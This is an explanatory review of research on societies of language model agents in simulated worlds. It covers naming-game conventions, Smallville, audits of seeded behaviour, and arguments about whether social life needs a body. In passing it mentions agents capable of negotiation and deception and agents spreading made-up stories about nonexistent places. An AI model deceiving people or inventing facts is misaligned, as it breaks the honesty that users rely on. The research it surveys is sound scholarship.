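# Embodiment, environment limits and emergent social behaviour among AI agents

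## Language model agents, simulated worlds and the claim in dispute

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly takes in a description of its situation, chooses an action and receives the result. A single agent can book a flight or repair software. Since 2023 researchers have also put groups of agents, first dozens and later thousands, in simulated towns, markets and games to see what they would do. Some groups have settled on shared names for things, divided up work, formed governments or fallen into conflict.

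Critics dispute that any of this amounts to social life. They argue that a society grows out of something these agents lack, but disagree about whether that is a body, a world that changes around its inhabitants, something to lose, or contact with reality. Others reply that agents now work on the open internet, with tools that send real mail and run real code, and that the objection applies to an older kind of experiment.

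### How an agent works

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and returns more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. The notation fits because answering a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. To build an agent that can act, engineers wrap the model in ordinary code, called the "harness", which writes the prompts, interprets the answers and keeps track of what has happened.

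One of the textbook's exercises simulates a café with three agents: two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, and a moody manager called Bernard. At each step, which represents ten seconds of game time, the harness puts what Dolores can perceive into a prompt (for example, Bernard complaining about the milk at the counter). The model returns a line of text describing what Dolores does next. The harness turns that line into a move in the game, and the simulation computes the outcome, which goes into a later prompt.

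Every prompt also includes a persona, a short text that gives the character's name, age, traits and habits. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a single word in the persona can change how an agent acts, plans and reflects. Behaviour that designers plant through a prompt, a role or a rule is *seeded*, and much of the argument over agent societies is about how to tell it from behaviour they did not plant.

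Agents that do office work run on the same loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes it for the company's programming agent. The user's request goes into the prompt, and the model can respond by calling a tool, which is a function that acts outside the agent's own text, such as running code, searching the web or sending mail. The model sees the result and continues, often for many rounds, until it writes a closing message and returns control to the user. OpenAI notes that because tool calls can alter files on the user's machine, the main product of a turn is often the changed code, and the closing message only signals that the work is over.

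A prompt has a maximum length, the context window, and in the standard design the computation required grows with the square of the prompt's length. Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the program sends the earlier messages again with each new one. This works for an afternoon, but an agent that spends weeks in a simulated town soon accumulates more history than the window can hold. The harness therefore keeps an external memory, a store of text outside the model, and copies selected pieces of it into the prompt. The best-known scheme, from the 2023 simulated town Smallville, keeps a time-stamped log of everything the agent has perceived and done. It selects entries by how recent, important and relevant they are, and occasionally has the model draw general conclusions from the log and adds them to it.

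*The Energy Society* (2026) cites work by Dai and colleagues in which a cruder form of memory, a plain list of past actions, was enough for rich social dynamics in a simple setting. In AI Village, a project of the British non-profit AI Digest that gives each of its agents a computer, an agent ends every session by adding a summary to a text document. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) reports that the agents choose to write down different things, which hints at something like personality. The design of the memory can also affect behaviour. In the café exercise, students give Dolores a memory that ranks bad experiences above good ones, leave Maeve's neutral, and compare how the two otherwise matched baristas get on under the same manager.

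The model's weights normally stay fixed during a run. Developers do train models on the outcomes of the models' own actions, but usually before the agents are deployed. Whatever an agent learns from its neighbours during a run is therefore stored as text. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep their identity, memories and routines in files, which they can rewrite and which the harness feeds back into the context. The agents adapt through these files, so an agent whose files are deleted starts again as a newcomer.

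How much this matters depends on what one wants from a society. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, think it matters a good deal because nothing that happens to a frozen model changes its underlying way of choosing, even though it can react to a shrinking bank balance in its context. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible but doesn't determine what the action will be. They attribute behaviours such as negotiation and deception to the combination of model, memory, tools and surroundings. On that view, an agent need not share its model's limits.

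### Simulated worlds

A multi-agent simulation runs many of these loops in one shared environment. The environment is everything outside an agent that determines what it can perceive, what it can do and what results from its actions. In a simulated town, that means a map, a clock and rules about who can hear whom, while in a simulated social network it means the feed and the algorithm that fills it. The actions an environment permits make up its action space, which can matter more than how capable the model is. For example, if no rule lets one agent give goods to another, agents cannot trade, however much they talk about it.

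A sandbox is an environment that its designers have closed, or nearly closed, to the outside world. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) places sandboxes between fixed tests and real deployment, and notes that designers of online platforms first used them to test systems before launch. Social scientists have also used a simulated city of more than 10,000 agents to study the effects of a hurricane and of a universal basic income, neither of which they could impose on a real population as an experiment.

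Sandboxes differ in *permeability*, the degree to which events inside them affect the outside world and outside events affect them. Permeability is zero, or close to it, in the café and much higher in AI Village, whose co-founder Adam Binksmith told Shaastra that the agents interact "with the real world in full chaos".

The practice is older than language models. In Thomas Schelling's segregation model of 1971, agents of two kinds move when too few of their neighbours are like them, and separate districts form although no rule requires them. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, agents gather sugar on a grid and form a stratified society although they all follow the same rules. Agents trained by reinforcement learning came next. They adjust their behaviour to rewards instead of following handwritten rules. In one such experiment, which Zhang and colleagues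 recount, agents in a world of movable objects learned on their own to use the objects as tools. Language model towns began with the 25 inhabitants of Smallville in 2023, and within two years a simulated social network could hold up to a million agents. By 2026 agents had open platforms of their own, including Moltbook, a social network whose members are mostly AI agents. Najarro and colleagues call this last stage artificial life "in the wild".

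A language model has been trained on more human writing about friendship, debt and revenge than any person could read. Schelling's agents had information only about the colour of their neighbours. But Downes and colleagues think that a language model, however sophisticated, has no interest in anything, while Schelling's crude agents had an interest in where they lived.

### The argument

That complaint is one instance of an argument with a common form:

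1. A society can grow only among agents that have X.
2. Language model agents in sandboxes lack X.
3. So no real society emerges among them.

Critics give different answers for X, and some say it is a body. Part of the background to that view is a five-level scale called World Scope. In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) adopted the scale from earlier work. Its levels are corpus, internet, perception, embodiment and social. They placed plain language models at the internet level and thought that wider perception and action could raise agents to the perception and embodiment levels. If the scale is read as the order in which to build agents, a body comes before society. But the scale doesn't show that agents must pass through every level, and Xi and colleagues themselves expected social phenomena to appear once agents were together.

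Another candidate is a rich and changing world. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object to simulations with preset tasks, limited dynamics and rigid measures of success. They want worlds and agents that reshape each other. *TerraLingua* (2026) similarly argues that fixed roles and a short list of possible interactions held back long-term development in earlier work.

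Downes and colleagues argue that language model agents lack stakes, meaning lasting consequences that make an agent's own future better or worse. They reason that a language model learns by predicting text, and a model that predicts a quarrel takes no part in it and is not harmed by it. Cooperation is a problem only for parties whose interests can clash, so they conclude that a model trained this way never had to solve it.

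The last candidate is contact with the outside world. In a closed simulation, the designers decide what agents can encounter. Najarro and colleagues note that the environment of an open platform is partly beyond anyone's control and has its own history, and they expect potentially far richer dynamics there.

Not all of these candidates can be added to a sandbox. A designer can give agents a located body in a simulated space, or add seasons, scarcity and death, but giving them contact with the outside would mean it was no longer a sandbox. And if the fault is in the model, redesigning the world will not fix it. Downes and colleagues disagree with Li and Tao about where the fault lies. Li and Tao blame the failures of social simulation on the design of environments, which implies that better worlds should close the gap. Downes and colleagues' view implies that a disinterested agent would stay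 disinterested even in a well-built world, but they concede that their pilot experiment cannot decide between the two.

Another version of the claim rests on a definition. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for a valid society of AI agents: members with their own objectives, common rules and governance, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained interaction for collective patterns to form. They conclude that valid AI agent societies "have not yet been achieved". Smallville fails because its inhabitants shared cooperative goals and were too few. Leaving the sandbox would not be enough either, since on their account agents scattered across the open internet lack the common protocol and means of settling disputes that a society needs.

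Lee and colleagues have a substantive reason for at least one of these demands, because competition and conflict require members who can act on their own objectives. Still, whether a group counts as a valid society depends partly on how "society" is defined. A group that doesn't count as one may still have formed conventions, and its failure to meet the definition is not a basis for predicting what it will do next.

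### Three readings of the conclusion

"No real society emerges" can mean at least three things. They need different evidence, and it helps to give them names.

On the *blanket* reading, nothing social can emerge in a sandbox. Chen and colleagues come close to this when they write that the rigidity of current simulations "stifles emergence", though elsewhere they say only that it limits what agents can do. One clear counterexample would refute the blanket reading, and conventions look like one. A convention is a shared way of acting that each member follows because the others do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that conventions formed among agents in ten of the twelve models it covers. Downes and colleagues, though sceptical, readily accept such results. In their view, emergence is easy to produce, even in a simple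 computer game with four rules.

The *selective* reading says that some kinds of social behaviour cannot emerge. Downes and colleagues hold the clearest version of it, which concerns cooperation, defection and the enforcement of norms, meaning shared rules whose breach the group disapproves of or punishes. In all of these, an agent could do better for itself by acting against the group. Agreeing on a name is different, because nobody gains by using a word that no one else uses. Agreement on names in ten of twelve models, or even in all twelve, is therefore not evidence against the selective reading. That evidence would have to come from an experiment that produces the disputed behaviour itself.

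In some experiments, groups of language model agents seem to enforce norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) cites groups that came to punish members who had failed to punish defectors. However, it cautions that the experimenter builds the stakes into the game, so the outcome follows largely from the payoffs. The experiments show that language models can sustain norms, but they do not show what stakes, if any, the models bring with them.

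A defender of the selective reading can use that to argue that the designers seeded the behaviour. But if every stake a designer supplies counts as planted, no sandbox experiment could ever be evidence against the claim, and the claim is no longer a prediction about what agents will do.

On the *transfer* reading, the results inside the sandbox can be accepted, but they tell us little about anything outside it. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. One of its tests is the public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. In eight of eleven models, the agents' first-round payments fell within the study's margin of equivalence to human ones. Human contributions decline over later rounds, but the agents' did not. Letting players punish others at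 a cost to themselves raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. The paper concludes that agent societies can suggest how an interaction will begin but are a poor guide to how it will develop.

That result concerns transfer to human beings, not to other agents working on real platforms. A sandbox that is a poor guide to human behaviour could still be a good guide to a marketplace full of software agents. Lee and colleagues want to study agent societies in their own right, so a mismatch with human behaviour need not be a defect for their purposes. Chen and colleagues worry both that simulations miss the complexity of human societies and that the resulting systems will fail outside "toy domains".

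An experiment that produced enforced norms would refute both the selective reading and the blanket reading, which holds that nothing social can emerge. Other evidence can refute the blanket reading alone, as the emergence of conventions does. The transfer reading is independent of both, because a sandbox could produce cooperation, punishment and an elected government and still be unreliable as a forecast.

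Open platforms complicate the dispute further. If agents on the open internet formed something everyone agreed to call a society, critics who had said that agents lacked contact with the outside could claim to have been right, while those who blame the model's lack of interests would have to explain the result. If little formed there, that would suggest contact with the outside is not enough, and it would remain unclear whether the agents had needed a body, something to lose, or a different kind of training.

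## What counts as emergent social behaviour

A pattern in a group is emergent if it arises from the members' interaction and nobody wrote it into any member or rule. Very simple systems can produce such patterns. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a grid of squares, each either live or dead. At every step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead square comes alive if exactly three are, and all other squares die or stay dead.

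A row of three live squares becomes a column in one step. The middle square has two live neighbours and survives, while each end square has only one and dies. The squares just above and below the middle have three live neighbours each, so they come alive. One step later the column becomes a row again. A particular arrangement of five live squares, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along the diagonal. It crosses the grid this way even though the rules include nothing about movement and the squares themselves stay in place.

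A glider in Conway's Game of Life is emergent, but nobody would call it social. Showing that something emerged among language model agents is therefore not very informative. It is more useful to ask what emerged and how much it required of the agents.

### From shared patterns to socialisation

The least demanding social pattern is a *shared pattern*, which requires only that many members do or know the same thing. A rumour that has spread through an office is one example. A street full of open umbrellas is another, although people opened them because of the rain and need not have noticed each other.

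A *convention* needs at least two actions that would work equally well, such as driving on the left or on the right, and each member has to track what others do and adjust.

A *norm with a sanction* is more demanding because an agent has to notice a breach, remember who committed it and respond, often at a loss to itself. The action space must also include a way to respond, such as a fine or exclusion.

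An *institution* is a set of norms organised around roles that outlast the people who fill them. A court, for example, keeps working when a judge retires. In a simulation, researchers can test for an institution by replacing its members and checking whether the roles and norms persist.

*Socialisation* is a lasting change in one agent's behaviour that its society caused. It comes last because it is the hardest to establish. An investigator has to follow a single agent, show that its behaviour changed, and rule out every cause other than its society. The order is only rough, since a newcomer can be socialised into a group that has conventions but no institutions.

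### Three tests for a claimed case

Anyone who claims that a pattern emerged should be able to say whether the designers seeded it, whether it disappears when the agents can no longer interact, and whether the model could have copied it from human writing without interacting with the other agents. Such copying was not a concern in older simulations, because their agents were not trained on human writing.

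Many published claims of emergent social behaviour would be hard to defend. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, extended 2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent language models read the simulated agents' instructions and flagged about half of them as steering the agents more than necessary. That figure is probably somewhat high, because the models also flagged personality descriptions that human reviewers thought legitimate. The same models correctly named the experiment's purpose 65% of the time from the instructions alone.

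The audit also reran five experiments with the suspect features removed. One studied the spread of a false news story, and its original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33%. Another experiment tested the theory that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original version, agents saw a full chart of who liked whom, and 61% of trios settled into the relations the theory predicts. When agents had to work out the relations from conversation, the share fell to 34%. Most of that drop came from making the theory harder to recognise.

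But in a simulation of friendship networks, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest after the experimenters hid the friend counts and made agents talk to each other first. In the news experiment, a third of the agents believed the story without any instruction to be biased. Seeding is often a matter of degree, so it helps to ask whether each part of a result came from the experimenters or the agents.

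### Smallville

In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) simulated two game days among the 25 agents of Smallville. They gave one agent, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at the café from 5 to 7 p.m., and another, Sam Moore, a plan to run for mayor. No other agent knew of either plan at the start. By the end, 13 agents (52%), including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight (32%), including Sam, knew about his candidacy.

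Five of the twelve agents who had heard Isabella's news came to the café. When the researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away, three mentioned other commitments and four said they were interested but had never planned to go. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other also rose, from about 50 of a possible 300 at the start to about 222 at the end.

Park and colleagues seeded much of this, including the party, its time and place, the candidacy, and the crush that led an agent called Maria to invite another called Klaus. They also wrote each agent's persona, with its family, friends and opinions of some neighbours. They didn't specify who would tell whom, who would help decorate, or who would turn up.

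The researchers never ran the town with conversation switched off. But they searched the memory of every agent who claimed to know the news, and each time they found the conversation in which the agent had heard it. Without conversation, the number of agents who knew each piece of news would presumably have stayed at one.

Copying from human writing explains more of the party's style than of its guest list. The model could have learned from its training text, without any interaction between agents, that hosts invite their customers and hang up decorations. Training text also seeped into one resident's description of her neighbour, named Adam Smith, as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. Park and colleagues suspected that the model's training had also made the agents too agreeable. Isabella, for example, rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, including a Shakespeare reading and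 a professional networking event.

Only the path the news took from agent to agent emerged, and it is a shared pattern. Isabella started with the party's time and place, five o'clock at the café, in her memory, so the agents didn't settle on them from among equally good options. Smallville therefore offers no clear case of a convention.

### A naming game by hand

In the naming game, which researchers have studied since the 1990s, a convention emerges from a few simple rules. In the minimal version, agents meet in random pairs to agree on a name for an object. One agent says a word chosen at random from its own list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Here is one possible game among four agents, A to D, who start with empty lists.

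| Exchange | Speaker and listener | Word | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | mip (new) | mip | mip | – | – |
| 2 | C to D | tok (new) | mip | mip | tok | tok |
| 3 | A to C | mip | mip | mip | tok, mip | tok |
| 4 | D to B | tok | mip | mip, tok | tok, mip | tok |
| 5 | C to B | mip | mip | mip | mip | tok |
| 6 | B to D | mip | mip | mip | mip | tok, mip |
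| 7 | A to D | mip | mip | mip | mip | mip |

After four exchanges, the two words are equally common. In the fifth, C knows both words and happens to say "mip", which B also knows, so B and C both drop "tok". If C had said "tok", three of the four agents would have been left with only that word, and the group would probably have settled on it. No agent sees the whole group or tries to make it agree.

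### The naming game with language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these rule-followers with language models. In the main experiments, 24 agents running the same model met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters, with both choices and the score, but didn't mention that there was a group.

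With each of the four models, the whole group reached agreement. Three models took no more than 15 population rounds (a unit of time that grows with group size), and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups with 26 names to choose from.

The designers gave the agents the aim of matching their partners, but didn't choose the winning letter or reward agreement across the group. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) later responded to critics in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, where they made purely local incentives a condition of emergence in the strict sense. Experiments that reward universal agreement, or show members what the whole group is doing, don't meet this condition.

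An agent's first move, before it has any memory, shows what it would do without interaction. On that move, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant preference among the ten letters, so two such agents would match about one time in ten. But when the pool was the entire alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move. If a group agrees on A for that reason, the agreement comes from a preference each agent already had and doesn't count as emergent social behaviour.

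**Collective bias.** Over many runs, some of the ten equally good letters won far more often than others, even in models whose first choices were even. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama 3.1 using only two letters, Q and M. The model chose M 50.8% of the time on its first move and 48.7% on its second, neither significantly different from half, but 56.3% on its third.

The cause is an asymmetry in how the model reacts to certain histories. An agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. With M and Q swapped, the agent went back to Q only 45% of the time. Later agents therefore meet M more often, succeed with it more often and stay with it.

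Flint Ashery and colleagues say that the bias appears in groups of individually unbiased agents, which is accurate for the first move. But the single model also has the lopsided reaction, and a researcher could find it by showing one agent the kind of history that brings it out in a group, where interaction produces that history.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used this method in a follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters. This let them simulate groups far too large to run with live models. Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference of a lone agent, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight"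 when alone, but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

Group size also affected how much the outcome depended on chance. Chance decided many runs in small groups, but above a certain size the same word won every time. That threshold was as low as two agents for one combination of model and words and around 10,000 for another. For two pairs of words, large Llama groups often failed to agree. Results from a group of 24 are therefore an unreliable guide to how a group of 24,000 will behave, even in an environment this simple.

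**Committed minorities.** Flint Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions. They took groups that had settled on one letter and added committed agents, which always played the other. In similar human experiments, a minority of about 25% was enough to change the group's convention. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with the weaker letter abandoned it even without committed agents.

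### Whether the models copied the result

Language models' training data includes text about coordination games, and for some models it presumably covers the naming game itself. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave the experiment's prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might just be reproducing their training data. They also noted that the simulation code cuts an agent's word list down to the last match, which in their view makes it trivial that the agent picks the same word again.

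In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues defended that rule as a standard part of the naming game that acts only within a pair. They then asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. The models recommended keeping the first successful letter, which works with one partner, but in a population different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would stay divided. Agents reciting a script about keeping the winning letter also would not have given it up when a committed minority arrived.

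Barrie and Törnberg are probably right that the models already had the habit of repeating a success. People bring prior knowledge too, and Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. But even an agent that knows groups tend to converge can learn only from its partners which of ten letters its own group is converging on, so the agents still need to interact to reach agreement.

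### What the naming game refutes

These agents had no body, and their environment consisted only of a partner, a list of letters and a score. They still formed a convention, so the sandbox argument is false as a universal claim.

Greetings, the meanings of words and the side of the road people drive on are all conventions, so a defender could reply that conventions are too minimal to count as social only by excluding these too, which is a serious drawback. The points do explain why agents try to match, but agents would earn just as many by agreeing on any letter or by staying split into stable pairs, which weakens the other possible reply, that the points built the result in.

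The result doesn't bear on the selective reading, because agents in a naming game have no incentive to act against the group. It shows that a nearly empty world is enough for a convention, but not that it is enough for an institution, which may need much more.

### Identical agents that became different

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) looked for agents becoming less alike, whereas a convention makes them more alike. They put ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid, all running the same small version of Llama 2, with no personas and no memories. In each of 100 steps, an agent could message others within five squares, rewrite a summary of its situation, and move one square or stay.

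Before the run, nine of the ten agents scored as the same type on a Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types, and the tenth differed by one letter. After the run, the agents fell into five types. Some had also picked up habits from each other. For example, one agent began adding hashtags such as "#cooperation" to its messages, a neighbour copied it, and a third agent did the same when it joined the pair.

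Takata and colleagues repeated the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges, including zero, at which agents could not receive messages from each other. Without messages, hashtags soon died out, agents rarely stayed in one place, and fewer personality types appeared, so interaction clearly had some effect. However, the most common type was the same at every range, including zero, and it was not the type that nearly all the agents had started with. Part of the change must therefore have another source, perhaps the way agents rewrite their own summaries. The questionnaire is also imprecise here, because the agents began close to the midpoint on three of its four scales, where a few different answers are enough to change the type.

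The messages are harder to judge. Agents told each other about caves, a hill and a hidden treasure, none of which existed, and the stories spread among those in earshot. By step 100, one agent's summary described what reads like a new institution, an alliance of ten explorers with a voting procedure and a rotating leadership. But the agents could only talk, take notes and walk, so a leader could decide only where to walk and what to talk about, and the results don't show that the leadership ever rotated.

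### When fluent text hides the pattern

Text of this kind is the subject of an objection by Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*. They start from the Bass model, a classic account of how a new product spreads. The share of people who adopt it at time t is

f(t) = [p + q·F(t)] · [1 − F(t)],

where F(t) is the share who already have it, p is the pull of advertising and q is the influence of other adopters. If a researcher raises q, the curve gets steeper in its later part, and everyone can see why.

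They then imagine the same process with 100 language model agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony, who discuss the product year after year. The run would produce thousands of pages of plausible conversation and perhaps the familiar S-shaped curve, but it would have no p or q to adjust. To find out what caused the curve, researchers would have to rewrite personas and prompts by trial and error. Because the dialogue is charming, they could easily mistake a good story for an explanation.

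Najarro and colleagues see the text as an advantage because a language model agent, though complicated, can be questioned about what it did. A square in the Game of Life is easy to understand but can do very little. They concede that the agent's answers may be false and should be checked against other evidence. They also require an emergent result to hold when incidental details of the set-up change, since otherwise it may be an artefact.

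Few studies have checked whether social behaviour recurs across runs, because most, like the Smallville study, report only one. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran one world of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. The agents had personas but no goals, and could post, send private messages or join group chats as they liked. In all ten runs, the agents interacted widely at first, then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. Some pairs formed again in separate runs, more often than chance or the individual agents' sociability would explain. Similarity in personality was a weak predictor of these pairs. Pairs whose first messages shared an unusually strong tone were about a quarter more likely than average to last.

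When Alisch and colleagues changed the model or the source of the personas in the same study, groups still formed networks, but the tendency of particular pairs to find each other again could no longer be distinguished from chance.

They also found something close to the adjustable causes that Zeng and colleagues miss. When they gave some agents the accumulated memories of others, the recipients' behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donors'. Swapping the personas, which the designers had written, moved it slightly less.

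## Whether social behaviour needs a body

The naming game shows that some kinds of social behaviour don't need a body. More demanding kinds, such as helping others to one's own detriment or punishing rule-breakers, might still need one. That depends partly on what counts as a body, and researchers use "embodiment" to mean at least three things.

### Three kinds of embodiment

*Physical embodiment* means having a body in the physical world, with sensors and the means to move or act. SayCan, a system Google researchers presented in 2022, has such a body. When a person asks for something in ordinary language, a language model helps a mobile robot with an arm choose among the skills it can carry out. A chatbot lacks physical embodiment. It runs on physical servers, but Ma and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that the same computation would give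 the same result on other hardware.

*Virtual embodiment* means having a body at a particular place in a simulated space, which limits what the agent can see and reach. The residents of Smallville are embodied in this sense, because they notice only what happens near them, whereas the agents in the naming game have no location.

*Internal embodiment* means monitoring and regulating one's own internal state, as living bodies do with temperature, water and blood sugar. The term comes from *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). Yoshida and Man (2025) described simulated agents with a simple version of it, in which each agent must keep its energy level within a safe range. According to Kadambi and colleagues, nobody had yet given internal embodiment in the biological sense to a multimodal language model, which handles images or video as well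 as text.

A system can have one of these without the others. For example, Smallville's agents have positions on a map but no energy level to maintain, and a designer could give an energy level to a program that has no position.

Some of the disagreement about bodies comes from different uses of the word "embodied". In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) count a simulated system as embodied if it senses its surroundings, acts on them and keeps its identity over time. Ma and Narayanan reserve the word for presence in physical space. A video game character is therefore embodied under the first definition but not the second, although both groups would describe its behaviour in much the same way.

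If a virtual or internal body is enough for social behaviour, designers can give agents one without opening the sandbox to the outside world. Only a requirement for physical bodies would rule out every society of software agents.

### Brooks on acting in the world

The best-known case for bodies in AI, Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), is older than language models. Brooks noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move about, sense their surroundings and stay alive, but a tiny fraction of that time to add language and expert knowledge. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place.

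AI researchers had mostly given programs tidy descriptions of situations to reason about, such as a list of blocks and their positions. Brooks thought the researchers had already done the difficult part by working out what in the scene mattered. He concluded that they should build complete creatures and test them in the real world.

Brooks's robots had no central model of their surroundings. Their control systems consisted of layers that ran in parallel, each linking sensing directly to action. In one robot, one layer prevented collisions, another made the robot wander, and another sent it towards distant places. The robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices.

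All of this is about single creatures. It applies to societies only if their members need the kind of intelligence Brooks had in mind, and simple social patterns don't need that intelligence. Agents with hardly any intelligence formed separate districts in Schelling's segregation model and settled on shared words in the original naming game.

The extra premise is more plausible for something like a court, whose members have to understand rules and apply them to new cases. But the evolutionary evidence is weak here, because it shows only the order in which animals on one planet acquired their abilities. Language models acquired language without first learning to move, by training on text that people with bodies had written. They may therefore have gained the benefits of embodiment from that text without having bodies themselves. Whether an ability was acquired this way matters little for predicting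 what a group of agents will do.

In a related argument, Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Their reason is that humans and other animals are the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, and all of them have bodies. Ma and Narayanan reply that a feature isn't a requirement merely because every known example has it. The same reply applies to societies, because until recently every society anyone could observe consisted of living things.

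In *Intelligence without Robots*, another early reply to Brooks, Etzioni agreed that researchers might want to study complete agents in real environments, but denied that this required robots. An operating system or a database is also a real environment that existed before the agent arrived, and experiments in it cost far less than experiments with robots. Brooks's demand for an environment that responds to the agent can therefore be met without giving the agent a physical body.

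### Birhane and McGann on language as something people do

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) make an argument closer to social life, because it concerns language. They object to two assumptions behind claims that language models have mastered language, namely that a language is a complete thing a model could capture and that data can contain all of it. They draw on the enactive approach in cognitive science, which treats the mind as something a living being does in its surroundings. On this view, language is an activity, and a text is only a trace of it.

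Human language, they argue, has three characteristics that language models lack:

- **Embodiment.** People speak with a body that has its own abilities and history. Tone, gesture and timing are part of what they are doing.
- **Participation.** A conversation takes shape between the people in it. Each adjusts to the other, and neither controls where it goes.
- **Precariousness.** The activity can break down, and the people in it have to keep it going. What happens in it therefore matters to them. Birhane and McGann distinguish this from precarity, the insecurity that some people suffer because of their place in society.

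Their main example is algospeak, the coded vocabulary people use on social media to get past automatic moderation. Someone might write "unalive" instead of "kill" so that a filter doesn't remove the post. People invent such words because they have something to say to someone and would lose out if the post disappeared. A language model can learn these words from later text without ever having needed them.

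Birhane and McGann conclude from this that language models in their present form are not linguistic agents in the way humans are. This conclusion extends to societies only if a society needs linguistic agents of the human kind. Ants divide labour without any language, so societies in general don't need such agents. A critic could restrict the claim to human-like societies, but then the argument shows only that a group of agents without human language isn't a human-like society, which few people would dispute.

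The enactive argument works better against the claim that agents' words express a relationship between them. If Birhane and McGann are right, when two agents write that they are "worried about the village", the words don't have that meaning for the agents. A researcher should then study what the agents do after the exchange and give little weight to how they describe it.

Participation is also the easiest of the three characteristics for a group to supply. Agents that remember each other can have a continuing exchange, which a chatbot that forgets each user cannot. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) turned the three characteristics into criteria and applied them to existing artificial systems. By their criteria, Cicero, a Meta program that negotiated with human players in the board game Diplomacy, has participation but lacks the other two. Cicero made alliances and played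 at a human level. So if their criterion for participation is fair, a system can negotiate and form alliances without a body. An enactivist would probably reject the criterion, since on that view the three characteristics depend on each other and can't be assessed separately.

### Kadambi and colleagues on internal states and helping

Kadambi and colleagues, writing in *Neuron* in April 2026, make the most directly social argument of the three. They think that people understand each other partly by using a model of their own body. In their opening example, a dinner guest asks, "Where is the salt?" A listener works out that this is a request, knows where their own hand is, and plans how to pick up the salt and pass it. Some brain regions are active both when a person performs an action and when they watch someone else perform it, and similar overlaps exist for emotion and touch.

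Kadambi and her colleagues also argue that signals from inside the body differ from other information because an organism has to keep them within narrow limits or die. These signals give experiences a good or bad quality and contribute to empathy. Language models have nothing like them. In *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), Kadambi says that current systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives". She and her colleagues expect that models with regulated internal states would cooperate more and be less likely to treat others with harmful indifference.

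Kadambi and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a perception test. In a point-light display, about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body, and even newborn babies respond to it as a person. Gemini 2.0 described one as a constellation. Later models recognised the figure, but all those the researchers tried in October 2025 failed when the image was rotated by 20 degrees. These failures don't show that the lack of a body caused them. Gemini improved a good deal between versions without acquiring a body, and the researchers expect more training and better designs to fix such problems. The test also involves no social interaction.

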